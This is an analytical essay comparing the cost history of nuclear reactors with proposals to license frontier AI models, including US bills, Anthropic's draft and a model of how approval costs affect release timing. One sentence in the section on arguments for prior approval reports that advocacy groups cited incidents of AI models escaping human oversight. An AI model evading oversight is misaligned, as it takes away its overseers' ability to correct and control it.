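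Exchange rates distort comparisons of cost levels more than comparisons of cost trends. In 2020 a yuan bought roughly 60% more in China than its exchange rate implied. Adjusting for this raises the cost of a recent Chinese reactor from about $2 per watt to between $3 and $4, which is about a third of Vogtle's estimated overnight cost. Conversions between European currencies are uncertain too. Hinkley Point costs about €14,800 per kilowatt at the average exchange rate of 2015, but €12,300 at a more recent rate of €1.15 to the pound. Either adjustment still leaves a large gap between the cheapest and most expensive plants.

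### Size, rules and repetition

The Asian record shows that large reactors don't have to get more expensive as a country builds more of them. It provides less evidence on whether smaller ones would be cheaper. Liu found no relationship between size and cost in China, but most Chinese reactors are close to one gigawatt, so there was little variation in size. Portugal-Pereira and colleagues compared a much wider range of sizes and found that reactors below 900 megawatts took an average of 5.9 years to build, while larger ones took 8.2. But size accounted for only about 8% of the variation in construction time, and the larger reactors also tended to be built later, under different rules.

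The effects of stable rules and repeated building are much harder to separate. China's central government keeps regulation steady and also coordinates which designs its companies build, so China has both advantages at once. Costs rose under the same central system when China moved to advanced designs, but those designs also added safety features, so the increase isn't clear evidence for the customization explanation. Japan is the closest to a case where the two effects can be separated, because it built quickly with a fairly varied mix of designs. This suggests that short schedules don't require strict repetition, but Japanese costs did not fall.

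Lower wages surely also make Chinese reactors cheaper than Western ones, but they explain the trend in costs less well. Average urban wages in China rose more than fivefold in real terms between 2000 and 2020, while the cost of reactors stayed about the same. Chinese builders must have offset the higher wages somehow, through productivity, cheaper components or state support.

Financing affects the buyer's total cost more than the cost of construction. Financing a ten-year project at 6% adds about 34% to the overnight cost, compared with about 10% for a typical Chinese plant. Cheap loans can't directly explain China's low overnight costs, which exclude interest, but they may lower them indirectly by letting state companies keep ordering reactors, which gives factories and crews steady work.

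## Small reactors and faster licensing as tests

Policies now under way in several countries separate the suspected causes somewhat better than the Chinese record does. Small reactors mainly change unit size, licensing reform changes regulation, and orders for identical plants reduce customization. These policies don't separate the causes fully, because most small reactors are also new designs.

### What small reactors have cost so far

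Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 megawatts each, a third or a quarter of a conventional reactor's output, and their makers hope to build many of the parts in factories. If large size drove costs up, small reactors should take less time to build, stay closer to budget and get cheaper with each copy. Long delays and large overruns would count against that explanation, especially if they continued after the first unit.

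| Project | Capacity (MW) | Construction began | Began operating | Change in cost | Latest cost per kW (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTR-PM, China | 200 planned, 150 achieved | December 2012 | December 2023 | About double by 2016 | 5,000 |
| Akademik Lomonosov, Russia | 70 | April 2007 | December 2019 (grid connection) | 9 to 37 billion rubles by 2015 | 10,000 |
| Darlington unit 1, Ontario | 300 | 2025 | After October 2030 | Above the C$7.7 billion budget | More than 18,000 |
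| NuScale, Idaho | 462 | Never | Canceled in 2023 | More than double | 21,600 |

These figures are in different years' money, and the Darlington figure includes interest and facilities for three more reactors, so the comparison is only rough.

The HTR-PM has two small reactors that heat helium gas and share one turbine. In 2016 its chief scientist, Zhang Zuoyi, expected it to start in 2018, only six to nine months late, according to Atomic Insights' *Will China convert existing coal plants to nuclear using HTR-PM reactors?*. He attributed 35% of the cost increase to materials and components, 31% to labor and the rest to delay. But the plant did not enter commercial operation until December 2023, according to World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1*. It took 11 years to build, two years longer than China's first EPRs and AP1000s. The plant achieves only 150 megawatts, which raises its cost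 from $5,000 per kilowatt to about $6,700, not counting the last five years of delay. Recent large Chinese reactors cost about $2,000 per kilowatt.

Russia's floating plant carries two 35-megawatt reactors on a barge. Patel's *Russia Sees Floating Nuclear Power Plant Costs Balloon* reports a fourfold increase in its cost. That overstates how much more expensive the plant became, because Russian consumer prices roughly doubled over the nine years between the two figures and the later one includes work at the port. Much of the delay had little to do with the reactors. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, moved construction to a second shipyard in 2008, and that yard then became insolvent, according to World Nuclear News' *Floating plant to be delivered in 2016*.

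These two plants are good evidence that small size alone doesn't make a reactor quick to build, but we can't infer much from them about whether the tenth copy would be cheap.

Darlington is a better test of size because its reactor, the BWRX-300, uses ordinary water and an existing fuel. The vendor, GE Vernova Hitachi, based it on a 1,500-megawatt design that the NRC had certified but nobody had built. In November 2026 the owner, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), announced that the first unit would miss its October 2030 start date and exceed its budget. World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026) reports that OPG blamed the vendor's unfinished engineering. The vendor also cited procurement, construction and inflation. OPG expects a new estimate by mid-2027.

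Keefer (2026) infers in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR Is Behind Schedule* that construction has moved ahead of the design drawings, a familiar problem at large plants. The Darlington overrun therefore suggests that an unfinished design can cancel out the advantages of small size, but it doesn't show that small reactors are inherently hard to build.

NuScale's project in Idaho, planned for a group of Utah utilities, was canceled before construction. Its estimated cost rose from $9,964 per kilowatt in 2015 to $21,561 in 2023, according to *SMRs*, a report by IEEFA, a think tank that favors renewables. NuScale blamed interest rates and the price of steel and other materials. The company had already won the first American approval for a small reactor design, so lack of design approval did not stop the project. Because the plant was never built, the project shows that the estimate rose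 and the buyers left, but not what construction would have cost.

### How many copies would offset the small size

Engineers often assume that a plant's total cost rises with its capacity to the power 0.6. Cost per kilowatt then varies with capacity to the power −0.4, and a 300-megawatt reactor compares with a 1,000-megawatt one as follows:

(300 / 1,000)^(−0.4) ≈ 1.62

The small reactor costs 62% more per kilowatt than the large one. If each doubling of the number built cuts its cost by 10%, its cost matches the large reactor's after n doublings, where 1.62 × 0.9ⁿ = 1. That gives n ≈ 4.6, or about the 24th unit. Because the first 23 cost more, the program's average cost doesn't match the large reactor's until about the 66th unit. By then the country has built 20 gigawatts.

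The answer depends heavily on both assumptions. The next table uses the 0.6 rule and two estimates, given earlier, of the savings from size, with the large reactor's cost held constant.

| Savings from size | Extra cost per kW at 300 MW | Unit that catches up, 5% learning | 10% learning | 18% learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healey's median | 34% | 54th | 7th | 3rd |
| The 0.6 rule | 62% | About 670th | 24th | 6th |
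| Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel | 89% | About 5,600th | 67th | 10th |

Under EIA's estimate, which includes the cost of large reactors' longer construction, the small reactor would be about 32% cheaper from the start. The case for small reactors depends on which of these estimates is most accurate.

Large reactors might also get cheaper with practice. Suppose the cost per kilowatt of both types falls by 10% with each doubling of units built, and a country builds the same total capacity of each. The small type gets 3.3 times as many units, or 1.7 extra doublings, but its latest unit still costs 35% more per kilowatt than the latest large one. The extra repetition would offset the small type's cost penalty only if both types improved by about 24% per doubling, which is faster than Wright found for airplanes.

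If the small reactor takes four years to build and the large one ten, interest at 6% adds about 12% to the cost of the small reactor and 34% to that of the large one. The cost gap including interest then shrinks from 62% to 36%, and the small reactor closes it at about the eighth unit. But neither of the small plants now operating was built quickly.

OPG's original budget assumed fast learning. According to World Nuclear News' *Canada's first SMR project*, the first Darlington unit was to cost C$6.1 billion and the fourth C$4.1 billion. Roads, cooling tunnels and other shared works were to add C$1.6 billion. Going from one unit to four takes two doublings, so the budget implies a learning rate of 18%. The budget also includes inflation, which should make later units more expensive, so the learning rate after adjusting for inflation is even more optimistic. At the 8% that Berthélemy and Escobar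 Rangel found for a firm repeating its own model, the fourth unit would cost C$5.2 billion, and all four with the shared works would cost about C$23.8 billion instead of C$20.9 billion.

Some of the planned saving may also come from not having to pay the one-time cost of a new design again, as in the larger French series, rather than from continued learning.

Vendors have repeatedly made their reactors bigger because of the cost of small size. Around 2002, Westinghouse abandoned a 600-megawatt design in favor of the larger AP1000 because the smaller plant was too expensive to compete. NuScale's modules grew from 50 megawatts each to 77.

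China is trying to combine small reactors with a large plant by connecting six reactors to one turbine of roughly 650 megawatts in its next version of the HTR-PM. Zhang (2016) argued that such a plant would cost only 10% to 20% more than a conventional one of the same size. The reactor vessel and the parts inside it make up about 2% of a conventional plant's cost, so even if they cost ten times as much, the whole plant would cost only 18% more.

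By the same arithmetic, repeating the reactor can save only a limited amount. Two six-reactor plants would bring the total number of these reactors from 2 to 14, or 2.8 doublings. If each doubling cut their cost by 10%, the vessels and internals would become 26% cheaper. But they would account for only about a sixth of the plant's cost, so the whole plant would become about 4% cheaper. Most of the savings would have to come from repeating the buildings, pipes and site work.

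### What the licensing reforms changed

The U.S. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024. It lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews and told the agency to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The law also set a 25-month target for deciding some applications to build an already approved design at an existing nuclear site.

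President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further, giving the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and ordering a wholesale revision of its regulations, with final rules due in November 2026. It also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to set strict limits on when it may demand design changes after construction has begun. The limits on design changes address the backfits of the 1970s most directly.

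The NRC took almost four years to license the new Vogtle reactors, but its recent approvals have been faster. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the NRC issued a construction permit for a BWRX-300 at Clinch River in Tennessee in September 2026, after 14 months and four months ahead of schedule. In November it approved Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule. This was its third advanced reactor permit of the year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026).

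That comparison makes the new process look faster than it is, because Vogtle's combined license also covered operation, while Clinch River and Long Mott each still need an operating license. The 14 months also exclude the review for the early site permit that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility behind Clinch River, obtained in 2019.

The permits are even weaker evidence about whether the safety rules themselves have become cheaper to meet. The NRC issued all three before its deadline for the final rules. According to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*, the agency's spokesperson attributed the early completion of the Long Mott safety review to a core team of experts and close work with the applicant. Better management of reviews can speed up approval without reducing the pipe supports or inspections a plant needs.

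In November 2025 Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-commissioned review led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build reactors, and blamed overlapping regulators and excessive caution. Its 47 recommendations included a single commission with the final say on nuclear projects and a more proportionate approach to small risks. Such changes could avoid some of the redesign that made each EPR different. But they could also lead owners to simplify a design they already know how to build, and so lose some of the benefit of repeating it.

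### Faster approval and cheaper construction

A faster permit by itself saves little on construction, because an owner spends most of the money after the permit is issued. Suppose a company has spent $150 million on a planned $4 billion plant when it applies. At 6% interest, cutting two years from the review saves about $18 million, or less than 0.5% of the plant's cost, plus some staff time and fees. A one-year delay during construction, after the company has spent $3 billion, costs $180 million in interest alone.

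Faster approval could still persuade more companies to apply, and it lets a vendor use what it learns from one plant in the next one sooner. TVA describes its permit as a repeatable path for other BWRX-300 buyers. If the NRC needs much less time for the second and third applications, standardization will have saved licensing work, regardless of how construction goes.

A fast permit can even raise costs if it encourages an owner to build before the design is ready. Canada's regulator licensed construction of the first Darlington unit in April 2025, and OPG was still waiting for engineering work 19 months later. According to Keefer, TVA wants more than 95% of its design finished before it starts construction, which would avoid much of this risk.

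Construction will test the regulatory explanation. If American plants built under the new rules need fewer redesigns and less supervision per hour of craft labor than Vogtle did, and cost much less, that would support it. It would count against the explanation if costs still doubled because of late drawings and poor management, even though the NRC ordered few changes. Another AP1000 in the United States would be the best comparison because its size and design would match Vogtle's, although its builders would also benefit from the experience gained there.

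Neither Clinch River nor Long Mott can provide this evidence soon. TVA has set no construction date for Clinch River and is still negotiating who will share the cost. Even if it started in 2027 and finished in five years, nobody would know the final cost before 2032. Dow said that receiving its permit for Long Mott was not a final decision to build, August reports. According to IEEFA, the estimated cost of four units of the Texas reactor design had risen from $2.5 billion to between $4.75 billion and $5.75 billion by 2023.

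The rules would also have to stay stable until then. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will oversee the NRC from January. Both parties have supported nuclear legislation, but if a later government reverses the reforms while plants are under construction, owners will again face changing rules.

### Orders for identical reactors

If customization caused the rise, a firm that repeats one design should see its costs fall even when reactor size and regulation stay the same. According to a US Department of Energy report cited by Pielke, it takes at least five to ten committed orders for one design to persuade suppliers to invest. If costs fall 10% with each doubling of the number of units built, the fifth unit costs 22% less than the first and the tenth about 30% less. Under the 0.6 rule, a 300-megawatt reactor's cost must fall 38% to match a large reactor's cost per megawatt,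 so even ten orders would not be enough.

Firm orders are much scarcer than plans:

- **China** had 36 reactors under construction in August 2026, most commonly the HPR, or Hualong One, according to Uranium Unleashed, in *Nuclear Executive Summary*.
- **Britain** committed in 2025 to two EPRs at Sizewell that copy the two at Hinkley Point. The government's estimate of £38 billion in 2024 prices is about a fifth below Hinkley's cost after inflation.
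- **Ontario** has approved construction of one BWRX-300. It has a budget for three more, which American Nuclear Society's *North American construction is back—smaller and faster—at OPG's Darlington* (2026) describes as units that "could follow".
- **Russia** plans four floating plants to supply a mine, three in use and one as a backup, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction starts on Russia's next floating nuclear power plant*. Each would produce about 100 megawatts, so they are not copies of the first.
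- **The United States** has plans with Japan for about ten BWRX-300s in Tennessee and Alabama, but no final decision to build even the first, at Clinch River.

Too many competing designs could prevent any of them from being built in the necessary numbers. *Technical Overview of Recent Developments in Small Modular Reactors* (2025) counts 18 active American designs. If each had to reach 24 units of 300 megawatts, the country would need 432 reactors totaling 130 gigawatts, more than the capacity of its present fleet. Most of these designs will have to fail before the rest can benefit from repetition.

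Evidence from repeated work is encouraging but limited. The second Vogtle reactor cost less to build than the first, according to the Energy Department report, and OPG refurbished the second of its older Darlington reactors in 250 fewer days than the first. In both cases the same organization repeated nearly the same job, the condition under which Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found savings. But refurbishing a reactor differs from building one, and two units are too few to show whether the savings continue.

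Darlington could provide a longer series, but an overly expensive first unit can make later learning look better than it is. If the first reactor costs C$8 billion without the shared works and the fourth costs C$6 billion, the learning rate is a respectable 13%, but the fourth still costs almost as much as OPG originally budgeted for the first. To be convincing, the results would have to show costs falling from unit to unit and the last reactor costing close to the planned C$4.1 billion.

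Before it announced the delay to the first unit, OPG expected to finish the other three in the mid-2030s. Sizewell will probably take at least as long. China may provide earlier evidence on small reactors. World Nuclear Association's *Xin'an HTR PM 600 2* cites satellite data suggesting that construction of China's first two six-reactor plants began in June and December 2024. If they take five or six years to build, their construction times will be known around 2030, but reliable costs may never be known.

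## What frontier AI licensing proposals would require

No law in the United States or the European Union requires developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to wait for government approval, as reactor owners must. The laws in force require them to publish safety plans, assess risks and report serious incidents. The main bill before Congress would add outside evaluators and let the government stop a dangerous model, but unlike a rival bill, it would not require companies to get permission before releasing new models.

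China already has the closest thing to AI licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, which in practice tests models before they launch. The rules mainly target forbidden content, political and otherwise, and don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

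### The first licensing proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) set out three things a government would need: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials know what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. The paper discussed licensing as a strong form of enforcement that could apply to developing or releasing a model.

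In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, an outline for a law. Companies would have needed a license from an independent body to develop advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have had to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The outline did not define "advanced" or specify whether an updated model would need a new license.

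Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether AI could work under approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and the government decides from the results whether it may sell the product. American drug regulation is the best-known example. They found that this approach fits AI poorly in several ways. An AI model's behavior can change when someone trains it further or connects it to other software, whereas a drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy. Regulators also can't estimate the probability of many possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help solve some of these problems.

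### How a compute threshold works

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them before anyone has tested them. Most proposals use compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 chips would reach in about 29 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

A developer can estimate compute in advance, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could use an eighth as many operations to match a model that once needed 10²⁶, and the new model would fall below the threshold.

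### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

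The bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later training, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Its duties increase with the developer's size, measured over three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
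| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Also hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

Registration looks the most like a license, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without it. But to register, the developer only has to pay a fee and file its addresses, contacts and main owners. The bill does not let officials refuse registration because a model seems dangerous.

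The bill does license the evaluators, who would judge whether, with a developer's precautions in place, the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a weapon the model helped build, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

An evaluator could not hold up a release. The developer would have 14 days to answer its recommendations, and the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting them. An evaluator could lose its license if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had pointed out the problem and the developer failed to fix it. That gives evaluators a reason to list every conceivable weakness, but they also have a reason to be lenient, because developers choose their evaluators.

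King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this arrangement to writing detailed technical standards into law, because evaluators can change their methods as models change.

The Secretary of Commerce could still issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, after preliminarily determining that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. An order would also cover modified versions of the model unless it provided otherwise. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supports the order, whereas under a licensing system the developer would have to make its case first.

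Developers would have to publish a new report when they substantially modify a model, for instance by adding a feature that needs a new risk assessment. Officials would have 180 days after the law passes to define "substantial", so it is not yet clear whether ordinary updates would require a new report.

The rules could also change while a company is training a model. Officials would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, and the bill does not exempt models already in development. This resembles a backfit in nuclear regulation, although changing a company's procedures may cost far less than changing a half-built plant. Developers get more protection when officials change the thresholds, because the change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. Officials can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they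 could not respond if cheaper training let dangerous models fall below the thresholds.

The July bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, with no end date. An earlier draft from June limited the override to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but considered it harmful overall because it would override state laws.

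### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The draft also relies on outside evaluators, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

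Blocking a model would be harder under Anthropic's draft bill than under the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

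Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state frontier laws, so developers would gain stable rules that only Congress could strengthen. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the wording on state laws.

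### A bill that would require permission

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules and set up a process for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system. The agency would decide what counts as "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed.

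The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which the summary defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that definition could include models already on sale. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

Senators from both parties have discussed an intermediate approach. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

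### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need the Commission's approval to release one.

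| Proposal or law | What it covers | What triggers it | Prior approval | After an update | Can the rules change midway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley, 2023 | Developers | Advanced or high-risk models, not defined precisely | Yes, timing unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Development of advanced AI | The agency's definition | Yes, before development | The agency keeps monitoring the model | Yes, the agency can move the threshold |
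| FRONTIER Act | Developers and models | Compute, then revenue and spending | No, only registration | New report if the change is substantial | Yes, with notice for thresholds |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers and models | Frontier development | No, but a court can block a model | Periodic evaluations | Safety standards, only through Congress |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Developers and models | Compute, then revenue | No | New report if the change is substantial | Mostly through new legislation |
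| EU AI Act | Models | Compute or a Commission decision | No | Duties continue | Yes, the Commission can change the threshold |

### Arguments for and against prior approval

Supporters of prior approval argue that some harms can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. Lawsuits may not deter a company that can't pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could spend $2 billion to remove a 10% chance of a $100 billion accident. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it owns.

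Supporters also distrust voluntary promises. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cite incidents in which models escaped human oversight, and argue that companies can't be trusted to write their own safety rules. They ask for binding government standards and more examination of models before release, but don't explicitly ask for licenses.

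The most practical objection is that nobody yet knows which tests would show that a model is safe. Officials relying on poor tests would delay harmless models and could still approve dangerous ones. They also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will rarely notice if they delay a useful one.

Other opponents worry about competition. A $20 million review is trivial for a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI but takes a fifth of a $100 million budget. Licensing also gives politicians power over particular companies, and Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects a fear of that power, because the executive branch had already targeted the company. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

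Both sides of the licensing debate cite nuclear regulation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that AI developers should have to show in advance that the chance of disaster is very low, as reactor builders do. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms in their proposal to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The last two comparisons are to controls on weapons and weapons material, not to the licensing of power plants.

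In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by contrast, the investor Marc Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for holding back civilian nuclear power and opposes slowing AI on similar grounds. The American cost record partly supports his warning. Rule changes during construction were expensive, but waiting for a permit before construction cost comparatively little.

### Regulating the developer

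Regulating AI companies instead of individual models would avoid some of the difficulty of licensing models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules to developers based on features such as their spending on AI research. Regulators could then examine a company's security, testing and internal use of AI without deciding whether each update creates a new model. A government could also license developers on this basis. American aviation regulators certify both airlines and aircraft designs.

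The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties follow this approach, but they still apply only to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Act's sponsors argue that tying the duties to large investments spares smaller companies needless paperwork.

The weakness is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying one that a larger company has published. A company with sound procedures can also make a mistake with a particular model. The FRONTIER Act has a further gap because its upper tiers cover only companies with both high spending and high revenue. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI but had not yet sold anything would not have to register, publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. It would still have to report on models it released, and the Secretary of Commerce could order it to stop.

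## Whether licensing could make AI development lumpy

Training runs, model releases, and the copies that customers use could each be lumpy, meaning that they come in large, indivisible units. Training runs are already lumpy for technical reasons. One run can occupy 100,000 chips for a month, and the developer has little to sell until it ends. Copies are more like solar panels than reactors. Once a model exists, making another copy costs almost nothing, although each copy needs chips and electricity to run.

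Licensing is most likely to change the release stage. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days on average in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's average fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days between July and late September. In November, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

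The steps between models have also become small. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index of AI ability, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had released a few weeks earlier. Developers also change models without renaming them. In May 2026 OpenAI revised the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers while people were using it, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

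### Why a fixed approval cost leads to batching

Suppose every approval costs a fixed amount F in tests, paperwork and staff time, however small the change. The developer keeps improving its model between releases, and after a year the improvements it is holding back would earn it g a year. If it releases a model every T years, it spends F/T a year on approvals. The value it forgoes grows from zero just after a release to gT just before the next, so it averages gT/2. The average yearly loss is

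F/T + gT/2

Releasing often makes the first term large, and releasing rarely makes the second term large. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(2F/g)

Manufacturers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock. If g is $320 million and an approval costs $10 million, the developer loses least by releasing every three months. It then loses $80 million a year, half on approvals and half on waiting. If an approval costs $160 million, the best interval is a year and the annual loss is $320 million. Monthly releases at that price would cost $1.9 billion a year in approvals alone.

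These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how fast the developer's improvements gain value.

| Growth in yearly value of improvements (g) | Best interval if approval costs $10 million | Best interval if approval costs $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| $32 million | 9.5 months | 3.2 years |
| $320 million | 3 months | 1 year |
| $3.2 billion | 4 weeks | 3.8 months |

A $10 million approval would hardly change the release schedule of a company with billions of dollars at stake, but a small competitor facing the same cost would release less often than once every nine months. A uniform fixed cost could therefore make development much lumpier at small companies than at the large ones that licensing mainly targets.

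The formula also leaves out how batching affects the review. A year's worth of changes probably takes longer to examine than a month's, and a regulator that reviews one model a year gets little practice. Both would raise F and encourage more batching.

### What approval delay adds

If each review takes D years, every improvement reaches customers that much later, and the developer loses another gD a year. With g at $320 million, a 30-day review costs about $26 million a year and a six-month review $160 million. This loss is the same however often the developer releases, so delay alone gives the developer no reason to batch improvements, provided it can have several applications under review at once. If the regulator accepts only one application at a time from each company, releases can't be closer together than the length of a review. A 30-day review would be longer than Anthropic's recent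 average of 26 days between releases.

Delay hurts a developer more if rivals keep releasing models during it. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. If a model's use halves every six weeks from the day it is ready, whether or not customers can have it yet, a 30-day wait would remove 39% of its lifetime use. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models easily, so the loss would probably be smaller elsewhere. It would also be smaller if every competitor had to wait equally long.

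### What government review has done to releases so far

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. The administration allowed a broad launch on July 8, and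 OpenAI began it the next day, 13 days after the limited preview.

Releases did not become rarer afterward. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the first week of September, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Anthropic's average interval between releases shortened in the months after the reviews began.

This is only weak evidence against batching, because the reviews were short and improvements may have been coming faster. 新智元 links the quicker releases to AI's growing share of AI research. In the formula, if the fixed cost of a release stays the same, g must grow about threefold to shorten the best interval from 46 days to 26. Faster research could therefore have hidden the effect of a moderate increase in approval costs on the release interval.

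China has tested models before launch for longer. The authorities test models directly over several rounds, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Digital Policy Alert records that 796 generative AI services had completed this review by the end of February 2026, or roughly 26 a month since the rules took effect in August 2023. Another 481 applications or functions had gone through a separate registration. Local offices register applications that call a model already on file, so these don't need a second national review.

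The outlet 新智元 counted at least 28 flagship models released by ten Chinese developers between January and late September 2026. That is about one per company every three months, compared with one every 33 days for Anthropic and every 44 days for OpenAI. Licensing may have slowed the Chinese companies, but they also have fewer advanced chips, and the count depends on what 新智元 considers a flagship. China's record shows that a country can test models before launch and still have more than one or two releases a year across its industry. But its tests mainly check for forbidden content, and a thorough search for dangerous abilities could take much longer.

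### What happened to drugs and medical devices

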